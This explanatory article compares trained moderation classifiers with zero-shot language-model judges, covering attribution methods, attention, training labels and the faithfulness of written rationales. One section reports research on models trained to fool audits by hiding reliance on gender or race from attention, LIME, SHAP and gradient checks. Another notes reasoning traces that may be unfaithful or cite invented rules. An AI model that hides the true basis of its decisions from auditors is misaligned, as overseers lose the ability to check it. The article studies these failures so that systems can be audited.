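# Trained classifiers and zero-shot language-model judges in content moderation: whose decisions can be explained and checked?

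## How do the two kinds of system decide, and what does each leave to inspect?

In content moderation, an online platform checks what its users post against its own rules and the law, and then removes an item, shows it to fewer people or leaves it alone. The largest services have too much content for people to check by hand, so software has to make the first pass. Users of Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of pieces of content in a quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

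A *fine-tuned classifier* is a model that developers train on labelled posts to return a score or a category. Its rules exist only implicitly in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A *zero-shot judge* is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that applies a policy given in its prompt without training on labelled examples of that policy. It can also write out a reason for its verdict, which supporters of language models in moderation count among their advantages. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025), a study for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, describes the hope that users might get a step-by-step explanation tied to specific policies instead of a bare "take down" or "leave up". Whether such an explanation lets anyone check the decision depends partly on how each system reaches its verdict.

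### From labelled posts to a score

To build a classifier, a platform writes a policy, and reviewers label thousands of posts as hateful, sexual, harmless and so on. Developers then take a model already trained on general text, run the labelled posts through it, compare each score with the human label and adjust the weights slightly to narrow the gap. After many rounds, the scores track the labels. In use, the classifier gives each post a score between 0 and 1 for each category. The platform picks a threshold, say 0.8, and acts on posts that score above it.

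opus-research's *opus moderation 1* is a small public example, and its developers are frank about its faults. At a threshold of 0.5 it catches only half of jailbreak attempts (messages written to get a chatbot around its safety rules), so they suggest a lower setting for screening, which will normally mean more false alarms. Another of its categories is close to useless. Across 600,000 rows of data the label for that category never rises above 0.535, which left training with almost nothing to work on, and the developers tell users to rely on the general toxicity score.

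The classifier learns from reviewers' decisions, never from the policy text itself. Wisniak points out that most machine-learning moderation works this way, and that the extra step of people applying the policy causes inconsistency. If half the reviewers thought a joke about religion was hateful and half did not, both opinions affect the weights, and no document records the compromise. Inspectors can ask for the labels, run test posts and look at the scores. They can also examine the weights, but in a model of this size those are roughly 150 million numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule.

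### From a written policy to a verdict

A zero-shot judge takes as input a post and a *policy prompt*, which is the written moderation rules. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, an open model from a moderation-technology company, has a simple input layout, with a block for the policy, a block for the content, and an instruction to answer 1 or 0. A language model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and everything earlier in the input can influence each new token, so the policy can affect the verdict.

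When the rules for a zero-shot language-model judge change, someone can edit the written policy without relabeling posts or retraining the model. According to Wisniak, OpenAI claimed that this cut the time needed for a policy change from months to hours with GPT-4.

A general-purpose chatbot model can judge posts without further training. Some developers also make specialised judges, trained in ways meant to help them follow policies that were not in their training data. *CoPE* (2025), the paper on an earlier 9-billion-parameter version of Zentropi's model, describes a system that applies policies of the developer's choosing and answers in under 200 milliseconds. Such a model may have been trained on many labelled posts, but it still counts as zero-shot if none of those labels came from the policy in the prompt.

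If the developers let a judge write more than its verdict, it can produce a *rationale*, the text it gives as the reason for the verdict. Some judges also write a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, before the verdict.

### A harmless post, flagged by both

Suppose a platform forbids posts that threaten or celebrate violence against people because of their religion, and a user posts, "My Muslim neighbours killed it at karaoke." The post is a compliment, since "killed it" is slang for performing very well, but both systems wrongly flag it. The classifier gives it a hate speech score of 0.91, above the threshold of 0.8. The judge labels it a violation, with the reason that the post celebrates the killing of members of a religious group.

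A moderator who receives the classifier's score of 0.91 knows that it was high but not why. The judge's one-sentence explanation is more useful, because any fluent English speaker can see that it mistakenly takes "killed" literally, and the moderator can overturn the decision in a few seconds. But the explanation may not show what went wrong inside the model. Perhaps the word "Muslim" was the main cause, and the same sentence about Methodist neighbours would have passed. An explanation is *plausible* if a human reader finds it convincing and *faithful* if it gives the actual cause of the decision, so the judge's explanation could be plausible without being faithful.

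There is some reason to suspect that a group's name can itself trigger a flag. When opus-research ran its classifier on harmless template sentences, the classifier wrongly flagged around 25% of those with sexuality-related terms and close to 0% of those with most other terms. The effect is real in that model but limited to some terms, so an average error rate would hide it.

### Where the rules sit, and whether there is a reason

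A developer chooses where a moderation system's rules sit (in labels and weights, or in a prompt) and, separately, whether the system writes anything besides its verdict. All four combinations exist. People often merge these choices, describing one kind of system as having hidden rules and a bare score, and the other as having a readable policy and a written reason. McKay does this in *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, which contrasts traditional classifiers, whose policies are fixed in training, with the new models, which take in the rules at run time and show their reasoning.

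Opus moderation 1 has its rules in its weights and returns only scores. By contrast, gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy from the user and writes out its reasoning about the content, according to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*.

GuardReasoner, released in 2025 by researchers at the National University of Singapore and elsewhere, is one of the less familiar mixed cases. It labels chatbot conversations as harmful or harmless. Its developers trained it on examples that pair each label with step-by-step reasoning. Its standard instructions contain no detailed moderation policy, so a user can read the reasoning for a label but has no detailed rules to check it against.

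By contrast, PolicyLM-1.7B applies a written policy but gives no reasons for its decisions. Musubi, a company that makes moderation tools, released it in October 2026. In *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) explain that it takes in the platform's own policy and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories in a single pass. They call it a "decision model", meaning one that scores a set of predefined answers and never writes a response token by token. Musubi chose this design for speed. Live chat has long depended on fixed classifiers because generative models take seconds per check, and PolicyLM applies custom rules at a classifier's pace. The platform turns the score into a yes or no with a threshold, as it would with any classifier. If the platform published its policy prompt, someone whose karaoke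 post was flagged could read all the rules, but the only information PolicyLM would give about the post is a score.

CoPE-B-A4B returns even less, only a 0 or a 1, where 1 means that at least one of the policy's labels applies. If the policy has several labels, the output does not identify which ones apply.

| System | Where the rules sit | What comes back | What a user could read |
|---|---|---|---|
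| opus moderation 1 | Weights | Scores | Neither rules nor reason |
| GuardReasoner | Weights | Reasoning and a label | A reason, no detailed policy |
| PolicyLM-1.7B | Prompt | Scores | The policy, no reason |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Prompt | Reasoning and a verdict | The policy and a reason |

Multimodal systems, which take in more than one kind of content, divide in the same way. *PolicyShiftGuard-3B* takes an image and a supplied policy and returns a verdict with a short reason, plus a risk category when it finds a violation. The hosting firm FriendliAI offers a 3-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral that takes text and images and returns only a confidence score.

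### Three things called transparency

People disagree about which system is more transparent partly because "transparent" can mean being able to see the rules, see why the system flagged a particular post, or predict what it will do with the next one.

A published policy prompt shows outsiders the rules more clearly than a trained classifier does, but the model may not follow those rules. Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) lists "steerability" scores, which rate how closely models follow a user's criteria. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.777 and Zentropi's own CoPE-B-S1 scored 0.766. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive model on the list, scored 0.516, and Llama Guard 4, a safety model from Meta, scored 0.045. Zentropi introduced the benchmark and makes CoPE-B-S1, so that model's high score deserves some suspicion, but Llama Guard 4's near-zero score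 is harder to explain by this conflict of interest. A platform could put its policy in Llama Guard 4's prompt, publish that prompt, and probably still get verdicts based on the categories the model learned in training.

Small edits to a policy are a harder test than whole policies. Suppose the platform responds to the karaoke case by adding a clause that allows slang such as "killed it". Musubi warns in its notes to *PolicyLM*, an earlier 1-billion-parameter version, that the model applies a custom policy as a whole and "does not reliably track single-clause edits". The model might therefore keep flagging the post even though every user could read the new clause.

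A rationale is meant to show why the system flagged a particular post, so its value depends on whether it faithfully reflects how the system decided. A system can fail to explain individual decisions even when its rules are fully visible, as PolicyLM does by design.

Someone deciding what to post, or an auditor deciding whether to trust the system, probably cares most about predicting its decisions. They can learn to do this without readable rules or reasons if they can try enough test posts. A classifier suits such testing because it takes little compute to run and normally gives the same post the same score. With a judge, the written policy helps a person guess the verdict before any testing, but how much it helps depends on the model. ROOST, a nonprofit that builds open-source safety tools, and Musubi arranged a workshop on this in October 2026. ROOST's *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?*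 (2026) asked participants to bring one section of rules they knew well and three to five examples. The organisers planned to run these through several open models to find where the models disagreed with the participants or with each other. If two models disagree about the same post under the same rules, the policy text alone does not determine the verdict.

### How far platforms have gone

Platforms have some evidence for switching to language-model judges. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), a study of moderation on the social network Bluesky, reports that in earlier work, proprietary language models beat the best commercial tools at detecting harmful content, but results were mixed on whether models can check posts against a community's own rules.

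Meta, the most prominent case, said in February 2024 that it had begun testing language models trained on its Community Standards, the rules for Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* described a test in which the latest language models outperformed both its existing automation and its human reviewers at detecting celebrity impersonation. Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps and rely less on outside contractors. The announcement doesn't use the term "language model", but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported the same day that large language models underlie the new tools.

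According to Meta's early figures, the systems caught twice as much violating adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught before. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promised to switch to the systems only where they had consistently done better than existing methods, and to have people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

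*Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests, and that Meta wanted AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. In internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. Staff complained that the rollout was too quick, that the models blocked harmless content and that Meta lacked adequate measures of performance. Meta rejected the criticism.

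In November employees told the Guardian much the same, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, that posts come down when they should stay up, and that users find mistakes harder to fix than before. They also said that some teams are half their former size. Meta replied with the 13% and 10% figures and pointed to its appeals process.

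Both sides could be right, because Meta's figures are averages, and an average can improve while one language gets worse. The figures are also relative. If reviewers get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, 13% fewer mistakes means 8.7 wrong. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of content in a quarter of 2025, but that is a percentage of everything users posted. With hundreds of billions of posts, it could still mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals, and it doesn't measure how likely a given removal is to be a mistake. Outside guidance is still to come, along with research that the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) describes.

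Meta's system has features of both kinds. It uses language models, but according to heise they were trained partly on past decisions by human reviewers in appeals, so some of the rules are in the weights, as in a trained classifier. Meta did not say in either of its March statements whether the models write a reason for each verdict. It offers users a support chatbot that it says makes it easier to see why Meta took their content down, but it has not said whether the chatbot's answers draw on any record from the system that made the decision. Without such a record, the chatbot could only guess at that system's reasons.

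## What can be learned about why a trained classifier flagged a post?

A classifier returns a score without a reason, but anyone who can run it can look for a reason afterwards. The usual tool is an *attribution*, a number for each word or image region that estimates how much that word or region contributed to the score. Researchers can compute attributions in several ways, which often give different results.

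### Deleting one word at a time

The simplest method, *occlusion*, needs nothing but repeated runs of the classifier. The auditor deletes a word, runs the classifier again and subtracts the new score from the old one:

attribution of word i = f(post) − f(post without word i)

Here f is the classifier's score. The classifier gave "My Muslim neighbours killed it at karaoke" a score of 0.91. Suppose the platform has since retrained the classifier, and the post now scores 0.81, still just above the threshold of 0.8.

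| Text given to the classifier | Score | Attribution of the deleted word |
|---|---|---|
| Whole post | 0.81 | |
| Without "Muslim" | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Without "killed" | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The auditor learns that the group's name raises the score more than the violent verb does. This is useful, and the auditor couldn't have worked it out from the score alone.

The auditor does not learn which rule the classifier applied, or whether it applied anything like a rule. A policy against religious hatred covers only posts about religious groups, so even a perfect classifier would lower its score for a real threat against Muslims if the word "Muslim" were deleted. An attribution of 0.46 could therefore come from a classifier that applies the policy correctly or from one that gives high scores to almost any mention of Muslims. Replacing "Muslim" with "Methodist" would help to distinguish the two, because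 the policy protects both groups. *xList-Hate* (2026) raises the related objection that highlighted words in hate speech detection show correlations, not decision logic grounded in a definition of hate speech.

Occlusion also fails when words are redundant. If a post contains two slurs and either one is enough for a score of 0.95, deleting only one leaves the score unchanged, so both get an attribution of zero.

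### Trying many combinations

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, handles duplicates by measuring a word's effect in every combination of the other words. It borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payout fairly among players:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with word i) − f(S) ]

S is any subset of the other words, s is the number of words in S, and n is the number of words in the post. The fraction sets how much each subset counts.

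For simplicity, this example removes only the words "Muslim" and "killed" and assumes the post scores 0.20 without either. "Muslim" adds 0.32 when "killed" is absent (0.52 − 0.20) and 0.46 when "killed" is present (0.81 − 0.35), so its SHAP value is the average, 0.39. "Killed" adds 0.15 without "Muslim" and 0.29 with it, so its SHAP value is 0.22. The two SHAP values sum to 0.61, the difference between the post's full score of 0.81 and 0.20. The occlusion values, 0.46 and 0.29, sum to 0.75, which doesn't match any difference between the scores.

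Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that split a score into a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have three properties: the contributions add up to the score, a missing word gets zero, and a word never loses credit when a change to the model makes it matter more. A seven-word post has 128 combinations of kept and removed words, and a 23-word post has more than eight million, so software has to sample them. Many of the samples are strange sentences, such as "neighbours it at karaoke", and a classifier's scores for text unlike anything in its training may mean little.

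LIME, a method from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also deletes words at random. It then fits a simple model g, a weighted sum of the words present, to the resulting scores. The software chooses the weights that minimise

Σ over z of π(z) × ( f(z) − g(z) )²

where each z is a copy of the post with some words missing, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The fitted weights are the attributions. If the classifier's behaviour around the post is far from additive, no weighted sum will describe it well, a limit that Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge.

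Attributions can expose flaws in a classifier that its accuracy score does not show. The best example in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, is a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on messages it had not seen. LIME revealed that it depended on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

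### Using gradients

The methods so far need only scores. Someone with access to the weights can also compute gradients, which measure how quickly the score changes as a word's internal representation changes. (A neural network turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding.) *Gradient times input* multiplies the two:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

where xᵢ is the embedding of word i. It is cheap, but it can miss an obvious cause. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a model with a single input. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the curve is flat, so the gradient is zero and so is the attribution, even though the input is the only possible cause of the output. A classifier that has reached its maximum score on a blatantly hateful post could have the same problem.

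Their solution, *integrated gradients*, starts from a blank baseline and moves towards the real post in small steps, adding up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f( x′ + t(x − x′) )/∂xᵢ dt

The baseline x′ is usually an embedding of zeros for text and a black image for pictures. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives the correct attribution of 1. The attributions always sum to the difference between the post's score and the baseline's.

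Sundararajan and colleagues derived the method from a list of axioms, and later work derived the same formula from other lists. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that every such proof fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance, so the method still rests on assumptions.

For images, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) built a heat map called *Grad-CAM*. A convolutional network, a common type of image classifier, produces a set of grids, each recording how strongly some visual pattern appears in each part of the picture. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each grid to get a weight, and then adds up the weighted grids:

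wₖ = average over all positions of ∂y/∂Aₖ

heat map = ReLU( Σ over k of wₖ Aₖ )

Here y is the score and Aₖ is the k-th grid. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the map highlights only regions that raise the score. The maps resemble those made by covering the image patch by patch, but take a small fraction of the computation. They are coarse, though, at 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. A map could highlight someone's jacket without showing whether the badge on it mattered.

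### Are attention weights an explanation?

Many networks combine information from different words by giving each word a share of the total, called its *attention weight*. The network produces these weights with every prediction, without extra computation, and a large weight can seem to show that the word mattered.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against this reading. They reasoned that if attention weights explained a prediction, the weights should roughly agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both ideas, mainly on recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word. On a large set of film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients, one of the other measures, averaged only 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For one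 negative review in which "waste" had seemed decisive, they found a very different set of weights that emphasized "was" and gave practically the same output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the weak correlations but objecting to the second test. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the rest of the network and searched for new ones separately for each text, so no trained model had produced the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not refute the first, since attention may provide "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation".

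Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to make predictions like the originals' but with attention weights as different as possible. To test the new weights, they passed them to a simpler model that processed each word without its context. On the film reviews, this model had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905 with the original weights and 0.700 with the new ones. On medical records about anaemia, the two sets did equally well.

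Learned attention weights often carry some information about which words matter, but I would not rely on them in an appeal over a single post.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the dispute was also mostly about simple networks with one set of attention weights. The standard version of BERT, a language model that developers often turn into a classifier, has 12 layers with 12 sets each, so an auditor would have to decide which of the 144 sets to rely on.

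### What the training labels add

No attribution can show why "Muslim" raises the score. The labels sometimes can. Training usually minimises a quantity called log loss. For a batch of near-identical posts, of which reviewers marked a share p as hateful, the average loss at a score of q is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and this is lowest when q equals p. Suppose reviewers marked 40% of harmless jokes about Muslims as hateful, but only 10% of similar jokes about Methodists. Training would push the scores towards 0.4 and 0.1, and so carry the reviewers' bias into the weights.

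Majority voting, a common way to settle disagreements, can make this worse. If two of three reviewers mark every such joke as hateful, every joke gets the label "hateful", and training pushes the score towards 1 without taking the third reviewer's opinion into account.

Researchers publish their labels, which platforms rarely do. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab for their dataset, *HateXplain*. They gave crowd workers definitions and examples, and kept 253 of the 621 people who tried a pilot task. Three workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The researchers excluded 919 posts from their analysis because all three workers chose different labels. Agreement was 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which was high for hate speech data at the time.

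Some of that disagreement comes from the design of the task. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) reports agreement of 0.75 for a Portuguese dataset in which two experts chose between only two labels. But some HateXplain labels look wrong. For *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed the 597 of 1,922 test posts on which a new model disagreed with the label. They judged 335 of those labels problematic, including "normal" labels on posts with derogatory language about a group. Even if every unchecked label was right, about one in six test labels would be doubtful.

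The workers also highlighted the words that justified each hateful or offensive label. In hateful posts, the content words they highlighted most were two slurs and "moslems", and these three words appeared in 30% of hateful posts. A classifier trained on such data could easily learn that naming the group is evidence of hate, as seems to have happened with the karaoke post.

Error rates by group show whether a problem like this affects the classifier's output. Mathew and colleagues measured how reliably classifiers ranked toxic posts above normal ones among posts that mention a given group, with 1 as perfect and 0.5 as chance. Their best model scored about 0.8 across groups but only about 0.7 for posts mentioning Asians.

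The removal also depended on the threshold. The karaoke post scored 0.81, just above the platform's threshold of 0.8, and would have stayed up if the threshold had been 0.85. Attributions explain the score, but only the platform can explain why it chose 0.8.

### Teaching classifiers to use the words people mark

Mathew and colleagues measured how well each model's attributions overlapped with the highlighted words, and they trained some models to put their attention weights on those words.

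Mathew and colleagues' most accurate model was a BERT classifier trained with the human highlights. Its accuracy was 69.8%, compared with 69.0% for BERT trained without them. But its attention weights overlapped less with the highlights, scoring 0.411 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.497 for BERT trained without them. A recurrent network trained with the highlights had the best overlap, 0.506, but its accuracy was only 62.9%. Mathew and colleagues concluded that accuracy is not enough to judge a model by, and that a slightly less accurate model with much better explanations might sometimes be preferable.

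Overlap with human highlights, however, measures whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful. One test of faithfulness deletes the words that LIME picks out and measures how far the score drops. The most accurate model did best on this test, perhaps because its predictions depended on words that people would not have chosen.

A classifier can improve on both accuracy and the plausibility of its explanations. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) describes a classifier with fairness-aware training that was almost nine percentage points more accurate than BERT. Its attributions also matched human highlights more closely than those of the two baseline models, under both SHAP and integrated gradients.

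*X-MuTeST* (Rehman, Kasu and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to Hindi and Telugu. Three annotators per language marked the hateful words in 6,004 Hindi, 4,492 Telugu and 6,334 English posts. Early agreement was between 61% and 80%, so the researchers gave the annotators more guidance and had them redo the work, which raised agreement scores above 80 out of 100 in every language. This makes the labels more consistent for training, though some of the annotators' original differences may have reflected real disagreement about what is hateful.

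Training has two stages. First, the classifier learns the labels while a second term in the loss rewards attention on the words people marked. Then the researchers replace the human marks with words that the model's own scores single out. To find these, they compare the score for the whole post with the score for each word, pair and triple of words on its own:

Δ = | f(post) − f(word, pair or triple alone) |

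A word's importance is a weighted average of these differences, with single words weighted most heavily. Taken literally, the formula oddly gives a difference of zero to a slur that scores as high alone as the whole post does.

The table compares X-MuTeST with the best competing result on each measure. "Overlap" is again the match with human-marked words.

| Language | X-MuTeST accuracy | Next best | X-MuTeST overlap | Next best |
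|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 88.8% | 87.4% | 0.623 | 0.575 |
| Hindi | 87.5% | 85.9% | 0.434 | 0.426 |
| English | 86.0% | 84.3% | 0.513 | 0.475 |

The gains are consistent but small, and the overlap figures partly reflect another model's choices. X-MuTeST's final explanation combines the classifier's top words with words chosen by Llama-3.1, a general language model from 2024. A user could therefore see a highlighted word that had no effect on the classifier. A model can also choose words that match the human marks and still give unreliable verdicts. In Hindi, Llama's words scored 0.426 for overlap with the human marks, almost as high as X-MuTeST's, but its verdicts were right only 52% of the time.

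### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods can give different answers about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had seen them disagree. One measure of agreement is the share of top words that two methods have in common. If the top two words are "Muslim" and "killed" under occlusion but "Muslim" and "karaoke" under LIME, the agreement is one half. In a separate survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of responses came from people who either chose between conflicting methods by an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite, or didn't know how to choose.

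Explanation methods also disagree about why hate speech classifiers flag a post. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026), the two methods that agreed most, attention and gradient times input, had a rank correlation of about 0.45. LIME's correlation with the other methods was near zero or negative, partly because LIME scores whole words while the others often score fragments of words.

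Two attribution methods can disagree and both be defensible, because they measure slightly different things. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model whose output is the smaller of two inputs. With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it alone limits the output. The Shapley approach behind SHAP gives each input half, because the output would be zero if either input were zero. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that, on a harmful-content classifier, integrated gradients spread credit over more words than SHAP did, so often no single word stood out.

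*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that attribution methods agree, and treating attributions as one check among several. The second suggestion seems sounder, because training can make two methods agree without making either of them right.

### Classifiers built to pass inspection

A more serious objection is that a developer with something to hide can shape the attributions. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this for attention in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*. They trained networks to tell surgeons from physicians using short biographies, with data in which gender was a strong clue. They then added a penalty for attention on words like "she" and "Mr":

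penalty = −λ log(1 − total attention on the forbidden words)

where λ sets its strength. In one recurrent network, the share of attention on gender words fell from 50% to below 0.1%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. Without access to gender words, accuracy was 93.3%, so the network was evidently still using them. Information about gender had passed into the representations of neighbouring words before the attention step. Three graduate students who saw the original highlights thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated highlights, the figure was zero.

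LIME and SHAP have a different weakness. Both test a model on altered inputs, which often look unnatural. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this with a classifier that judged criminal defendants by race alone, but switched to an irrelevant feature when a trained detector recognised an altered input. Standard versions of LIME and SHAP then failed to flag race as important. The experiment used tables of data, but deleting words from a post also produces unnatural inputs, so a similar trick might well work on text.

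Gradients can also be manipulated. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) merged a BERT classifier with a second network that had almost no effect on the predictions but produced very large gradients for the first word of any text. When sorting reviews into positive and negative, the merged model gave the same answer as the original 99% of the time, but the share of texts in which the first word had the highest gradient attribution rose from 8% to 99.5%. With integrated gradients, that share rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%, because the method gives identical attributions to any two models with identical outputs. But it rose to 48% when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients.

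All three tricks take deliberate effort, and these experiments give no evidence that any platform has used them. The tricks matter most when the company under audit supplies the model or the attributions. An auditor who can submit posts directly has a simple safeguard: swapping "Muslim" for "Methodist" produces an ordinary sentence that a detector like Slack and colleagues' is unlikely to recognize as a test.

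## What does a language-model judge's written reason show?

An auditor has to compute an attribution for a trained classifier's decision, but a zero-shot judge can give a reason in plain sentences along with its verdict. What that reason can show depends first on when the model wrote it.

### One verdict, from prompt to reason

Suppose the platform that received the karaoke post uses gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI advises developers to write the policy prompt in four parts: an instruction on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not break the rules, and a few short borderline examples. The platform's criteria might include rule H1, against threatening people because of their religion, and rule H2, against celebrating violence towards them. The platform puts the policy in the system message, which the model's operator controls, and the post, "My Muslim neighbours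 killed it at karaoke", in the user message.

The model first writes a reasoning trace, in which it may go through the rules and compare readings of "killed it". It then writes its answer in the format the prompt specifies, from a single 0 or 1 to a full record. OpenAI's template for the full record has five fields, in this order: violation, policy category, rule numbers, confidence and rationale. For the karaoke post, the record might list a violation of H2 with high confidence and end with the rationale "The post celebrates the killing of members of a religious group."

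### Before or after the label

Because a judge writes token by token, each part of its answer can depend only on what came earlier. Call the trace t, the label y and the rationale r. For a given policy and post, the probability of the whole output is

P(t, y, r) = P(t) × P(y | t) × P(r | t, y)

The rationale appears only in the last factor. If the platform stopped the model right after it wrote the label, each label would be just as likely, so the sentence about celebrating a killing cannot have caused the flag. The sentence may still be accurate, because the model produces it from the same post, policy and trace.

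The instruction to write a rationale can affect the model's reasoning because it is in the prompt from the start. OpenAI reports that the model reasons more carefully when the prompt requires a rationale, possibly because the instruction leads to a better reasoning trace.

The trace comes before the label, so it can influence the label, but P(y | t) might be almost the same for every trace the model is likely to write. Some evidence suggests that traces matter in hard cases. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models identify the rules that a chatbot conversation violates. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to very high made little difference when each rule stood alone. It added 5.5 points when rules had exceptions and conditions, and 14.5 when the policy also used invented concepts. These results concern the overall effect of more reasoning. The experiments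 discussed later examine whether a particular sentence in a trace changed a particular verdict.

Some companies that sell access to reasoning models hide the trace and show customers a summary instead. The summary does not affect the label, and readers cannot tell what it omits without seeing the trace.

| Text | Can it influence the label? | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace, before the label | Yes, but it need not | Rules considered, readings of the post, doubts |
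| Justification, after the label | No | The rule and the facts offered in support of the label |
| Summary of a hidden trace | No | The gist of the trace, with unknown omissions |

If the karaoke trace included the line "'killed it' is probably slang, but posts naming Muslims are high risk", an auditor would know what to test next. The justification about celebrating a killing does not reveal this. A summary might state only that the model considered slang and found a violation of H2, which would be true but would not help the auditor.

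Developers can decide how much a model reasons before its verdict and what form that reasoning takes. The template in *LPG* (2026) has three stages: a statement of what the user seems to want, an assessment of the rules that look relevant, and a verdict that must cite numbered rules. For the karaoke post, the model would have to give a reading such as "praise for a performance" before it reached the rule about violence. In *AdaGuard* (2026), the model generates a reasoning trace for a policy in the prompt only if it rates the case as hard enough to need one, so some verdicts have no trace to inspect.

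### The main example, gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard on October 29, 2025, in two sizes, with roughly 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it as an open version of an approach behind Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained on policy-labelling tasks, with a reward for matching the correct judgments of human experts.

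The open models are versions of OpenAI's general gpt-oss models that were further trained to reason from a supplied policy. They still count as zero-shot judges for a platform that writes its own rules, but their extensive training in moderation affects their verdicts.

For the main scores in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI put several policies in the prompt at once and counted an answer as correct only if the label was right under every policy. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 46.3% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b scored 43.6%. OpenAI's much bigger general model, gpt-5-thinking, scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. The larger gpt-oss model without the moderation training scored 32.5%, so that training added almost 14 points.

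The 46.3% score counts a prompt as correct only if the model labels every policy correctly, so it can be much lower than the model's accuracy on individual policies. For example, if a prompt contained five policies and a model labelled each correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, it would get all five right only 47% of the time (0.86⁵ ≈ 0.47). OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't calculate the error rate for a single policy. The measure also ignores the model's reasons, so a correct label counts as a success even if it follows a nonsensical trace.

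OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still outperform the model, and it recommends considering one for more complex risks. OpenAI did not directly reward the model for reasoning traces that looked good. This is probably wise, since a model rewarded for presentable reasoning could learn to write it regardless of how it reached the label. But OpenAI warns that the traces can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt.

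A trace can contain an invented rule and still accurately describe how the model reached its verdict. Suppose the trace for the karaoke post cites a ban on mentioning religion alongside any violent word, and the platform has no such ban. Because the model wrote the trace before the label, the invented rule may have led the model to choose its label. The trace would then be an accurate record of a bad decision, and anyone with a copy of the policy could spot the error.

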